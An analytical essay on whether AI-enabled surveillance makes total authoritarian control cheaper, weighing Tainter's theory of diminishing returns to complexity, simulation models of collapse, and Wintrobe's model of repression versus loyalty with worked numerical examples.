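# Diminishing Returns to Complexity and the Cost of Total Political Control

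## What total control means and the costs it carries

The cost of political control is what a government spends or gives up to find and stop organised opposition to its rule. It includes the wages of police and informants, the price of cameras and software, the favours that keep generals and officials loyal, and the harm done when police target the wrong person or a censor disrupts ordinary business. Writers on authoritarian rule disagree about whether this cost is rising or falling.

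One side holds that no government can keep total control for ever, because the effort required keeps growing. Its supporters usually start from the work of Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who argued that societies get less and less back from each layer of organisation they add, and they usually cite the growth of China's spending on internal security as evidence. If a larger and more varied society takes more effort to watch, and each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, then a regime that insists on watching everything must sooner or later run short of money or willing staff.

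The other side holds that AI makes surveillance and enforcement so cheap that their cost no longer matters. *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, a commentary in African Arguments on surveillance across the continent, opens by arguing that dictatorship used to need informants, prisons and police files, but a state can now buy some of that work as software. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) goes further, arguing that the technology for all-pervasive surveillance already exists, so only policy and budget priorities determine whether a country has it.

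Much of the writing of 2026 falls between these positions. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, grant that AI may make repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run, but they think prediction errors set a limit that better models won't remove. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, expects autocrats' costs to rise, because a regime that sees everything still needs people to act on what it sees. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, argue that AI's effect depends on the country. In their view, it has not given established autocracies total control, but it has made the basic equipment affordable for governments that could never have built China's system themselves. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using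 "control" and "cost" to mean different things.

### Total control and survival

In this dispute, total control means a regime's ability to detect and stop any organised opposition anywhere in its territory, including inside its own apparatus. The security apparatus is the police, secret police, paramilitaries, censors and informants who enforce a regime's rule at home. A regime that breaks up ninety-nine conspiracies out of a hundred does not have total control, and neither does one that watches the public closely but cannot tell what its own colonels are planning.

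*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines totalitarianism by the complete, enforced subservience of the whole populace to the state. Total control is different because it depends on whether people who want to organise against the regime can succeed, not on how far people obey. A government could tolerate grumbling, private religion and the occasional strike over unpaid wages and still have total control, provided it could stop any of them once they turned into organised opposition.

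Regimes survive with much less than total control. Carrozza and colleagues, citing the China Dissent Monitor, report that public dissent in China has kept rising even as digital surveillance has deepened. Many of these protests concern wages, land seizures or local corruption, so the count alone does not show that the Communist Party has failed to stop a political challenge. The protests against covid lockdowns in late 2022 are better evidence. Despite heavy censorship, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper and some directly criticised the central leadership, but the party remained in power.

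Iran is a harsher case. Its government had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but millions of people still took to the streets across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed thirty thousand. In Russia in 2023, the threat came from the state's own armed forces, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent a column towards Moscow, but Vladimir Putin stayed in power.

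The length of a dictatorship is weak evidence of whether it had total control or could have paid for it. North Korea's Kim dynasty has lasted 76 years, according to 80,000 Hours, but a regime might have enough resources to survive indefinitely and nowhere near enough for total control. The fall of a dictatorship is also weak evidence that surveillance had become too expensive. The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge lost wars, and other regimes changed course or collapsed after a leader died or stepped down.

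### What a regime pays for

Direct spending on police, prisons, cameras and software is the most visible cost. At least eleven African governments have together spent over $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance of their cities, according to March 2026 research by the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies, summarised by African Arguments. Nigeria accounted for over $470 million of that, Mauritius for $456 million and Kenya for $219 million.

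A ruler also has to buy loyalty with money, jobs, services or privileges, which political scientists call co-optation. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains such generosity by arguing that the state needs only a few engineers to run its AI systems but cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep the whole pool.

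A ruler must also supervise the enforcers. Subordinates shirk, steal, lie and sometimes plot, and economists call the ruler's resulting losses, together with the expense of watching them, agency cost. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the covid health codes of angry bank depositors red so that they could not travel to a protest. This may have suited the officials, but it showed the whole country that a public-health tool could be used for political control, and Beijing's credibility suffered.

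Officials can also resist being supervised. China's Zero Trust system compared records across more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky recounts that local governments started rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, still expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who leak, refuse orders or deliberately work slowly.

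Errors do harm even when nobody records them. A false positive is a harmless person or message that a system flags as a threat. Under China's health-code system, some people received a red code and went into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. Such mistakes use up staff time, and people learn from them that obedience does not keep them safe. A false negative is a threat the system misses, and it does no harm until the missed opposition becomes dangerous.

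Control damages the economy when it spills over into activity the regime has no wish to stop, which in censorship is called overblocking. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan described using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan relatives' visit to the Great Wall. When the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, the application deleted all of it, including the ticket information. That loss was trivial, but the same fault might matter in software that companies have built on Chinese models, and Pan says nobody knows how common it is. Covid restrictions, whose official purpose was public health, strained the economy on a far larger scale, and that strain was among the pressures that led Beijing to drop most of them in December 2022.

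Finally, the regime has to maintain its surveillance models. People who know that a machine is scanning their messages invent new slang, change platforms or leave their phones at home, so a model that worked last month now predicts their behavior poorly. The regime has to retrain it repeatedly and retain engineers who can do that work.

Of these costs, only direct spending and some of the upkeep and supervision are likely to appear in a security budget. Mortgage subsidies for programmers are recorded elsewhere in the accounts, and public resentment isn't recorded at all. A regime can therefore cut its security budget while increasing the costs outside it. For example, dismissing the staff who check a system's alerts saves their wages but leads to more wrongful arrests.

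### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Whether control becomes cheaper per person as the state watches more people depends on its fixed and marginal costs. The fixed cost is what the state must spend on the system however many people it covers. The marginal cost is the cost of watching one more person. The average cost is the total cost divided by the number of people watched.

A hypothetical state can monitor its people with either software or informants. The software costs $9 million a year to run, plus $1 a year for each person it covers. Informants need no central system, but each earns $1,000 a year and can watch 50 people, which works out to $20 per person a year.

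| People watched | Software, total | Software, per person | Informants, total | Informants, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $9.1 million | $91 | $2 million | $20 |
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 | $20 million | $20 |
| 9 million | $18 million | $2 | $180 million | $20 |

Informants are cheaper for a small town, but software is cheaper above about 474,000 people. The savings grow with population because the fixed $9 million is spread over more people, while each additional person adds $1. Real spending partly follows this pattern. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million inhabitants, and Nigeria, with well over 200 million, have spent similar amounts on city surveillance, or roughly $350 a head in Mauritius and about $2 in Nigeria. Part of that gap probably reflects differences in coverage, since $470 million cannot put cameras across all of Nigeria.

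The cost in this example depends heavily on the assumption that every person is equally easy to watch. If 100,000 of the 9 million left their phones at home and talked only face to face, and human agents had to follow them at $2,000 per person a year, the software would still cover the other 8.9 million for $17.9 million, but watching the remaining 1 percent or so would cost $200 million.

Both sides of the dispute can find support in those figures, because it is cheap to watch almost everyone but expensive to watch everyone. A regime that only wants to survive can stop at 8.9 million people and accept the risk from the rest. One that wants total control has to pay to watch the last 100,000, and these are the people it has most reason to worry about, since anyone planning serious opposition has a motive to join them. How AI changes the cost of total control therefore depends mainly on how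 it changes the cost of watching the hardest cases. Total control could remain expensive even if the average cost fell a long way.

### Three tests of rising cost

"Control is getting costlier" can mean that total spending on control is rising, that this spending is rising faster than the government's budget or GDP, or that each unit of control achieved costs more than it used to. One of these can be true while another is false, as the example of a second invented country shows. All sums are adjusted for inflation.

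| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $1,000 billion | $2,500 billion |
| Government budget | $250 billion | $700 billion |
| Spending on internal security | $20 billion | $35 billion |
| Security as a share of GDP | 2% | 1.4% |
| Security as a share of the budget | 8% | 5% |
| Planned protests stopped before anyone gathers | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per protest stopped | $10 million | $7 million |

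Security spending has gone up by 75 percent, but the burden on the state has shrunk, and each stopped protest costs less than before. By both measures the government's position has improved, even though the rise in spending alone could suggest that it was heading for trouble.

If the police instead stop only 2,500 protests in year 10 and the other figures stay the same, the average cost rises to $14 million per stopped protest. The extra $15 billion has bought only 500 more stopped protests, at $30 million each. This is the pattern that Tainter's argument requires, a falling marginal return, in which one more unit of spending brings less benefit than earlier units did. But security still takes only 1.4 percent of GDP. A country that is growing fast enough can pay for diminishing returns for a long time, so a rising cost per stopped protest does not by itself show that a regime cannot afford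 control. Security spending would also have to take a growing share of the budget or of GDP.

The cost per unit of control is also by far the hardest of these quantities to measure, because nobody has a good unit. Arrests and deleted posts show how busy the police and censors are, but successful control often leaves nothing to count. African Arguments describes a protest planned for Sunday that the authorities detect on Saturday. The organisers learn that the state has seen them, and the protest never forms. If the authorities stop fewer protests from one year to the next, people may have given up trying or may have learned to hide, and spending figures alone cannot show which.

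### What AI systems can do in 2026

In the past, much of the work of surveillance was reading letters, listening to tapes and looking at photographs, and people had to do it. Language models now read and summarise text, and transcribe and translate speech, far faster than clerks could. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years such models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in translation, law and other fields. He warns that a surveillance system built on them could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available.

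Ball illustrates the change with the US National Security Agency, whose mass collection of data Edward Snowden revealed a little over a decade ago. The agency had spent billions of dollars, and the success it could show Congress was finding one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. It could collect far more data than it could analyse. Ball thinks current models could combine such data, analyse it in real time and advise police on whom to seize and where.

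Cameras can now do something similar with faces and number plates. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six AI systems that governments already use, including British police vans with live facial recognition, American number-plate readers, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. They describe a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance, and find features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies.

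AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reduce staff costs more generally. This year the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Neither government has yet shown that it can do this. Gunitsky also quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who said that some of the network's presenters do not exist and was pleased that they need no salary.

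AI makes messages cheaper to read, but it may not lower the overall cost of sorting them. The models that help a censor go through messages also help everyone else produce them, and Pan told Truex that the net effect on cost is unknown. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider AI good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions of ordinary people. Physical force has changed least so far. An AI agent can draw up a list of names overnight, but police officers still have to make the arrests. Even Amodei, who worries about a drone army that would obey orders human soldiers might refuse, writes of it as something for the future.

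## Tainter's theory of diminishing returns to complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) set out to explain why societies as different as the western Roman Empire, the lowland Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest quickly lost most of their political organisation. The book has only a few paragraphs on policing, but its argument looks general enough to apply to police forces as well as irrigation systems.

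Tainter uses "complexity" to mean the number of distinct parts, roles and controls in a society, together with the organisation that binds them. He says a society collapses when it loses much of an established level of complexity within a few decades, and he counts a slower or milder loss only as decline.

### From problems to collapse

In Tainter's theory, societies become more complex as they respond to problems. A society facing failing harvests, raids or unrest might build canals and appoint officials to run them, raise a standing army or open a new tax office. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, stresses that people accept complexity because it usually solves the problem, and do not seek it for its own sake, since it means more work.

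Each addition to a society's complexity then needs upkeep. Soldiers and clerks eat food that other people grow, and the more specialists a society has, the more effort goes into coordinating them. These burdens seldom go away, because armies rarely shrink and taxes rise more often than they fall. Tainter gives the example of the British navy, which shrank from 542 ships in 1914 to 114 in 1967 while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 4,366 to 33,574. C. Northcote Parkinson, who compiled the figures, blamed bureaucrats' self-interest. Tainter thinks this explanation is too simple, because administrators were also a growing share of the staff in private industry, where waste costs a firm money. The comparison is also rough, since warships in 1967 had capabilities that those of 1914 lacked.

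People also tend to use the best solutions first, which is a good reason to expect later ones to cost more. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, and the diseases that remained were harder and more expensive to cure. Tainter divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because nobody would expect people to live twice as long when spending doubles.

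If so, the marginal return on complexity eventually falls. At first, each addition brings more benefit than the one before. Past a certain point, each addition still raises total benefits, but by less than the last, and if the society keeps adding, total benefits eventually shrink. It may then be paying for a much larger state and getting no more from it than it once got from a small one.

In Tainter's theory, falling marginal returns lead to collapse by using up a society's reserves. Falling returns alone are no reason to collapse, because an extra official may be worth having even if the previous one was worth more. A state can meet ordinary troubles out of ordinary income, but a great invasion or a run of bad harvests calls for stored wealth or spare capacity, and a society that spends more and more just to maintain itself will use these up. Meanwhile, taxpayers get less for their money,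 so provinces do better by breaking away and peasants see little point in defending the state. Given enough time, a large shock will then arrive and the society will collapse.

Tainter argues that a society can't simply stop adding complexity once it gets the most benefit for the resources it uses, because new problems keep arising. Hunter-gatherers can often respond to a shortage by spreading out over a wider area, but a dense farming population usually can't, so it has to organise further.

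### Rome's larger state

Rome, Tainter's main example, at first profited from expansion. After the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, they stopped taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces. But the Romans could seize each treasure only once, and they had to pay for garrisons and governors every year. Augustus ended the policy of expansion, and later emperors had to fund the army, the administration and the capital's free grain mainly from taxes on farming.

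In ordinary years those taxes were just about enough. When they were not, emperors put less silver in the coins, as Nero first did in AD 64. The denarius averaged about 92 percent silver in his reign and 58 percent under Septimius Severus (193–211), and by the 260s the coin that had largely replaced it contained less than 5 percent.

The reign of Marcus Aurelius (161–180) best illustrates the loss of reserves. His predecessor had left a surplus of 675 million denarii. Long wars against Germanic tribes and a plague that lasted about fifteen years exhausted it, and Marcus had to auction imperial valuables, raise new taxes and debase the coinage further. The state therefore had few reserves when invasions and civil wars nearly destroyed it between 235 and 284.

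Diocletian and Constantine rescued the empire by enlarging the state. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000, four imperial courts replaced one, and the civil service may have doubled. To pay for this, the government made villages jointly liable for tax and tied tenant farmers to the land. One writer of the time complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. In some provinces between a third and a half of the arable land went out of use. Overtaxed peasants did little to resist the invaders of the later empire, and in 476 Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

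Tainter sees diminishing returns here, since the later empire spent far more on its army and administration and was at best as secure as before. The rise in cost is well documented, but the benefit is harder to judge. If the empire would otherwise have fallen apart in the 280s, the larger army gave the west almost two more centuries, which may have justified the expense. The eastern half also went through Diocletian's reforms and survived the fifth century, so the added complexity can explain the western collapse only in combination with differences in wealth, frontiers or luck.

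### Simplification and new energy

The eastern empire is Tainter's best example of a state that survived by becoming simpler. Plague killed between a quarter and a third of its people after 541, and by the middle of the seventh century it had lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces, to the Arabs. Heraclius had already halved military pay in 616. Around 659 the government halved pay again but still could not afford it, so it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. It also merged civil administration in the provinces into the army. Soldiers now fed themselves and fought for their own farms, and after 840 the empire nearly doubled in size.

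Tainter calls such deliberate simplification rare, and the Byzantines turned to it only when they had no money to do anything else. It was also painful, as cities shrank to fortified hilltops and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. According to an essay on the website Resilience, Tainter doubts that industrial societies could still choose to simplify by consuming less.

The other escape is a new source of energy, which raises returns across the board and makes further complexity worthwhile again for a time. Ancient states got this energy by conquest, and early modern Europe got it from colonies and later from fossil fuels. Several European states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700 without gaining lasting security, because their rivals did the same, and Tainter thinks they could never have sustained this competition on Europe's resources alone. He expects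 returns to start falling again after each such gain, but gives no way to predict how long that will take. Anyone who applies the theory to surveillance therefore has to ask whether AI will also raise returns for a time.

### A society of labourers and administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned the argument into a simulation. Their society has 400 members, each representing something like a family line, with links between randomly chosen pairs. Everyone starts as a labourer. An administrator produces nothing but makes every directly linked labourer more productive. A labourer who already has one administrator gains nothing from a second. In each period the society produces

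E = R(N_L + N_C^φ)

where N_L is the number of labourers without an administrator and N_C the number who have one. The exponent φ is slightly above 1 and represents the advantage of coordination. R is the period's luck, a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 1 and occasionally much lower. Whenever output per head falls below a fixed need, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most links. Complexity here is simply the number of administrators, so the return on complexity is the change in E after one more appointment.

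The table uses the averaged version of their formula, with R fixed at 1, φ at 1.05, and a 5 percent chance of a link between any two members.

| Administrators | Labourers without one | Coordinated labourers | Output | Change from the latest appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 | – |
| 1 | 379 | 20 | 402 | +2.2 |
| 10 | 234 | 156 | 435 | +3.2 |
| 34 | 64 | 302 | 466 | about 0 |
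| 100 | 2 | 298 | 398 | −1.4 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 261 | −1.4 |

The first administrator has links to about 20 labourers, none of whom were coordinated before. Most of the thirty-fourth administrator's links lead to people who already have an administrator, so the gain barely offsets the loss of one more producer. Each later appointment removes a labourer and coordinates almost nobody new. The earliest appointments do better in the full simulation than in the table because the best-connected people are appointed first.

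The society would do best to stop at 34 administrators, where output peaks, but under its rule it appoints another after every shortage. If each member needs one unit of output, a value of R below about 0.86 causes a shortage even at the peak, which happens in roughly one period out of ten. At around 100 administrators, output falls short in every period, even with the best luck, and the society keeps appointing administrators until no labourers remain.

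Schunck and colleagues find that the society survives longer if coordination is more effective (a higher φ), if members have enough links, or if people sometimes change roles at random. Survival times become very long once an average of at least one person changes role per period, although much rarer changes can shorten survival by filling the administration sooner. A society can also survive while producing too little. When each member has a 2 percent chance of changing role in each period, slightly more than half end up as administrators, and output settles at about half of what the society needs.

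The collapse follows from two assumptions: that every shortage leads to another appointment, and that administrators leave office only by chance. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge the second as a limitation but defend it with Tainter's view that societies seldom simplify by choice. They also mention a simulation by Guzmán and co-authors in which food supply limits the size of the warrior class and collapse becomes rarer once societies are complex. A finance ministry that capped the police budget would have much the same effect as that food limit. The model shows that Tainter's story is consistent, but not how often real governments behave like the 400 members.

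### Complexity or depleted resources

Ugo Bardi, Sara Falsini and Ilaria Perissi got a similar curve from a different cause. Their model has four stocks: nonrenewable natural resources, the economy, bureaucracy (including armies, courts and priests) and pollution. The economy draws on resources, part of it turns into bureaucracy, and everything ends up as pollution. Each flow is proportional to the size of the stocks it connects, so a large economy uses up resources quickly, and a nearly empty resource stock yields little however large the economy is. The economy and the bureaucracy grow for a while and then shrink, and production plotted against the size of the bureaucracy looks much like Tainter's graph.

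Bardi, Falsini and Perissi have described what their model means for Tainter's theory in conflicting ways. The abstract of their preprint, *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), presents the results as support for his hypothesis. But in the journal version (2019), which has the same title, they wrote that the model does not support diminishing returns to complexity as the cause of collapse, and attributed the decline to diminishing returns from natural resources instead. Ten days after that version appeared online, a blog post, *Why do Societies Collapse?* (2019), again described the study as confirming Tainter's ideas.

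The journal version describes the model better. Its equations multiply production by one plus the size of the bureaucracy, so an extra unit of bureaucracy adds less to production only after resources or the economy have shrunk. The curve looks like Tainter's because all the stocks rise and fall in sequence. The Roman evidence is similarly ambiguous. An emperor short of silver would debase the coinage whether his army cost too much or his mines were running out, and Bardi and colleagues remark that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain.

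The two explanations predict different results when a state cuts its bureaucracy. In the Schunck model, going from 100 administrators back to 34 would raise output from 398 to 466. In the four-stock model, halving the bureaucracy during the decline does not restore the earlier prosperity, because the resources are gone. The Byzantine recovery looks more like the Schunck model, but it depended on farmland, which renews itself, so it is weak evidence about states that depend on mines or oil. A police state could run out of money either because its apparatus achieves less and less or because its oil income falls, even if its police remain just as efficient.

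### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that nobody has measured the curve. Tainter concedes this in the book. No ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed for a quantitative test, so he asks instead whether the framework makes sense of the Roman, Maya and Chacoan cases. All three collapsed, so they cannot show how often societies with falling returns survive. The Byzantine and European cases in his 2006 article partly address this.

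A related complaint is that the theory can explain any outcome. *Mapping out collapse research*, a review of the field, reports the view that Tainter's is the most compact theory of collapse because it applies to every society without adjustment. That is a doubtful advantage, since any collapse can be explained by returns falling too far and any survival by simplification or new energy. Testing the theory would require measuring falling returns before the outcome was known. Tainter says that not every trend follows the curve and that a decline in any one area may be reversible, but these limits make a failed prediction easier to excuse.

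Other scholars attribute collapse to causes such as climate, invasion, debt and conflict within the elite. Bardi and colleagues cite a count of about 210 theories for the fall of Rome alone. The archaeologist Karl Butzer, whom Schunck and colleagues discuss, wants models of collapse that avoid simplifying assumptions, although he too finds that economic or fiscal decline usually comes first. Tainter replies that complex societies have armies and granaries to deal with invasions and bad harvests, so historians still have to explain why a society that had coped with many of these crises failed to cope with one.

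Tainter makes this case best when he discusses the abandoned farmland. Exhausted soil cannot fully explain it, because farmers also left land in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year. A lack of labour cannot fully explain it either, since some owners gave up estates that still had tenants and slaves, and the worst-affected provinces were not always the ones that barbarians had raided. He concludes that taxes were largely to blame. His argument is less convincing for the plague under Marcus Aurelius, which killed up to a third of the people in some areas and would have strained almost any state.

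Some critics doubt that "collapse" is a useful word, since art and literature often outlive a government. Tainter answers that he means a political process, which may or may not affect the arts. John Michael Greer, a writer on industrial decline, argues in *How Civilizations Fall* that Rome declined in steps, each followed by a period of stability at a simpler level. This pattern fits badly with a sudden fall, and limiting collapse to politics does not explain the periods of stability.

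### From problem-solving to policing

Tainter lists the rising cost of internal control among the reasons why returns to complexity fall, and argues that rulers who cut the benefits they provide must spend more on force. But he admits that figures are rare, and only infers that obedience grows more slowly than spending. His one statistic is that total crime in the United States rose by 258 percent between 1960 and 1973 while spending on law enforcement rose by 332 percent. He does not say whether the spending figure allows for inflation. If it does not, real spending per crime fell by about a fifth, because US consumer prices rose by about half over those years. The number of crimes also measures the size of the problem rather than how much control the police achieved.

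The idea that people use the best solutions first applies fairly well to policing. Police can arrest open critics of the government before looking for careful conspirators, so within any one year the last threats will be the most expensive to find. For the same reason, the last 1 percent of people accounted for most of the cost in the earlier example of software and human agents. Control will not necessarily cost more the next year, because the police may have better methods by then.

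Tainter's theory implies a lasting rise in the cost of total control only if one also assumes that a more complex society makes opposition harder to find and that better methods do not make up for this. One must also assume that the regime insists on total control, because a regime that wants only to survive can give up some control, as the Byzantines did.

The simplest argument that society outgrows its police is based on the number of possible relationships. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 possible ties, so 10 people have 45 and 100 people have 4,950. Doubling the population doubles the number of taxpayers but roughly quadruples the number of possible ties. Suppose each taxpayer provides $100 a year for security and each possible tie costs one cent a year to watch. Watching every tie then costs more than the taxpayers provide once the population passes 20,001.

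The arithmetic is correct, but police do not have to watch every possible tie, because most pairs of people never meet. If each person has 150 contacts on average, a country of 10 million has 750 million actual ties, compared with about 50 trillion possible ones. At one cent each, watching the actual ties costs 75 cents per person. That figure stays the same as the population grows, unless people in larger populations have more contacts or each contact becomes harder to watch. Both could happen, but neither follows from the formula. Police can also watch people instead of pairs, since a tap on one phone covers every call its owner makes on it. Secret ties are harder to watch because they may not appear in phone records, but even then police can follow the suspects they have without checking each one against the entire population.

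The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made a more general argument in 1956, in work that Tainter counts among the origins of complexity science. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. If there are d possible disturbances and r possible responses, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any single response, the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below d/r. For example, police who have three kinds of response to twelve kinds of opposition will be left with at least four possible outcomes, and they will sometimes fail if only one of those is acceptable to the regime. The police therefore need new responses as people invent new ways to organise.

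Ashby's law concerns the number of responses, not their cost. A new response may require a new department or only one more instruction to existing officers. The condition about outcomes also often fails. A regime that cares only whether people gather does not need separate responses to a strike meeting, a student march and a religious procession, because a curfew can stop all three.

The regime can also reduce the number of disturbances by banning independent associations, requiring permits for travel or forcing everyone to use the same few communication services. This makes society simpler and easier to police, but it may also remove some of the specialised activity that produces the state's income. A ban on opposition parties probably costs the economy little, but a ban on private firms or foreign trade could cost far more than it saves on policing.

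## How a dictator divides money between repression and loyalty

A regime can stay in power through co-optation as well as policing, and it can shift toward whichever gets cheaper. Tainter's theory does not deal with this choice, but the economist Ronald Wintrobe built a model of dictatorship around it.

### Power from two inputs

Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, treats a ruler as producing power from repression and loyalty, much as a firm produces goods from labour and machines. Repression means restrictions on speech, the press and opposition groups, and its cost includes the police, courts and prisons that enforce them. Loyalty means trust in the regime. The ruler buys it with favours and can withdraw them from anyone who turns disloyal.

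Mertens (2000), in *Economic Sanctions in a Dictatorship Model*, writes the ruler's problem in roughly this form:

minimise P_L × L + P_R × R, subject to π(L, R) = π*

L and R are the amounts of loyalty and repression, P_L and P_R are their prices, π is the power they produce together, and π* is the level of power the ruler has chosen. Loyalty and repression both have diminishing marginal returns. In the cheapest mix, the last million spent on police adds as much power as the last million spent on favours. If the police added more, the ruler could move money from favours to police and get the same power for less.

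Repression also affects the price of loyalty. Moderate repression lowers it, because supporting the opposition becomes riskier and more people back the regime. Heavy repression raises it, because even loyal citizens start to expect punishment and see less to gain from loyalty.

Wintrobe's two main types of ruler want different amounts of power. A "tinpot" wants just enough to stay in office and spends the rest of the money on palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. A "totalitarian" wants as much power as possible. Wintrobe's 1998 chapter, *The tinpot and the totalitarian*, gives Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and the Shah of Iran as examples of tinpots, and Nazi Germany and the Communist dictatorships as examples of totalitarian rule.

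The totalitarian comes closer to wanting total control, but in the model he usually runs short of loyalty before he runs short of money. Suppose that power is the square root of R × L, where R is repression and L is loyalty, and that loyalty equals 150 units minus half the amount of repression. With 100 units of repression, the ruler has 100 units of loyalty and 100 of power. Raising repression to 150 lowers loyalty to 75 but brings power to its peak of 106. At 200, loyalty falls to 50 and power drops back to 100, so this ruler would stop at 150 even if extra police cost nothing.

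Economic growth increases loyalty at every level of repression, because people give the regime some of the credit. If growth adds 50 units of loyalty in this example, the totalitarian's best level of repression rises from 150 to 200. A tinpot who needs 100 units of power reduces repression instead. If growth raises the tinpot's loyalty from 100 units to 125, the repression needed falls from 100 units to 80. If a recession cuts loyalty to 75, the repression needed rises to 133, so losing 25 units of loyalty changes repression more than gaining 25. Peter Howlett, in Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* (1999), reports Wintrobe's view that the Shah fell after making the classic tinpot mistake of relaxing repression as the economy got worse.

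Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, tested these predictions on 128 countries between 1967 and 1992, using published ratings of civil liberties and political rights. They classed the countries with the worst ratings in 1988 as totalitarian, those with the best as democracies and the rest as tinpots. In the totalitarian group, growth generally went with less freedom, as the model predicts. Among the tinpots, several estimates linked a shrinking economy to less freedom, which also fits the model, but some linked a growing economy to less freedom. The test is rough, because the first version of the classification put India, a democracy, among the tinpots, and because the ratings measure repression but give little indication of whether a ruler wants power or personal luxury.

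### When the price of repression halves

Growth works through loyalty, whereas cameras and software mainly change the price of repression. To isolate the effect of that price, suppose power is still the square root of R × L, but loyalty costs $1 million a unit however much the ruler represses. Repression also starts at $1 million a unit, then falls to $500,000.

| | Before | Tinpot | Totalitarian, fixed budget | Totalitarian, budget grows with power |
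|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of repression | 100 | 141 | 200 | 232 |
| Units of loyalty | 100 | 71 | 100 | 116 |
| Power | 100 | 100 | 141 | 164 |
| Spending on repression | $100 million | $71 million | $100 million | $116 million |
| Spending on loyalty | $100 million | $71 million | $100 million | $116 million |

The tinpot represses more than before but spends less on it, and keeps the savings. The totalitarian with a fixed budget spends the same and gets 41 percent more power. In the last column, each extra unit of power lets the ruler collect another $0.5 million in taxes and confiscated property. The ruler spends all of this on repression and loyalty, and security spending rises by 16 percent. Most real rulers probably fall between these types. Mertens's ruler wants both power and consumption, and usually buys more power when its price falls.

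When the price of repression halves, security spending falls if the ruler buys less than twice as much repression as before, and rises if the ruler buys more than twice as much. A tinpot's security spending can also rise if repression is a good substitute for loyalty. Suppose a tinpot needs 200 units of repression and loyalty in any combination, each unit costs $1 million, and he has been spending $50 million on repression and $150 million on favours to buy loyalty. Once the price of repression halves, it is cheapest to drop the favours and buy 200 units of repression for $100 million. This doubles the security budget but halves the total cost of staying in power.

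The totalitarian who stopped at 150 units of repression is a different case, because the loss of loyalty limited him. Halving the price of repression halves his bill for it, but he represses more only if he uses the savings to buy more loyalty or if the new methods damage loyalty less than the old ones.

Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely than human informants to reduce people's trust in one another and in the regime. Students filling in a questionnaire may react more mildly than people whom the police have visited.

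### Soviet privileges and "spin" dictators

The prices in Wintrobe's model can be something other than money. In *Cooption and Repression in the Soviet Union*, Gershenson and Grossman (2001) describe the Soviet ruling elite, the nomenklatura, as facing the same kind of choice. Bringing more people into the Communist Party lowered the elite's own standard of living, while relying on repression put its members at risk of becoming victims themselves. Gershenson and Grossman assume that the elite extended each policy until it believed a little more would do it as much harm as good, and they use this to explain how Soviet policy changed over time.

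Since nobody can measure what the elite perceived, this method could explain almost any mix after the fact. But the two costs are plausible. Cheaper surveillance would not remove the elite's fear of a purge, and might well increase it if the dictator used the same system to watch officials.

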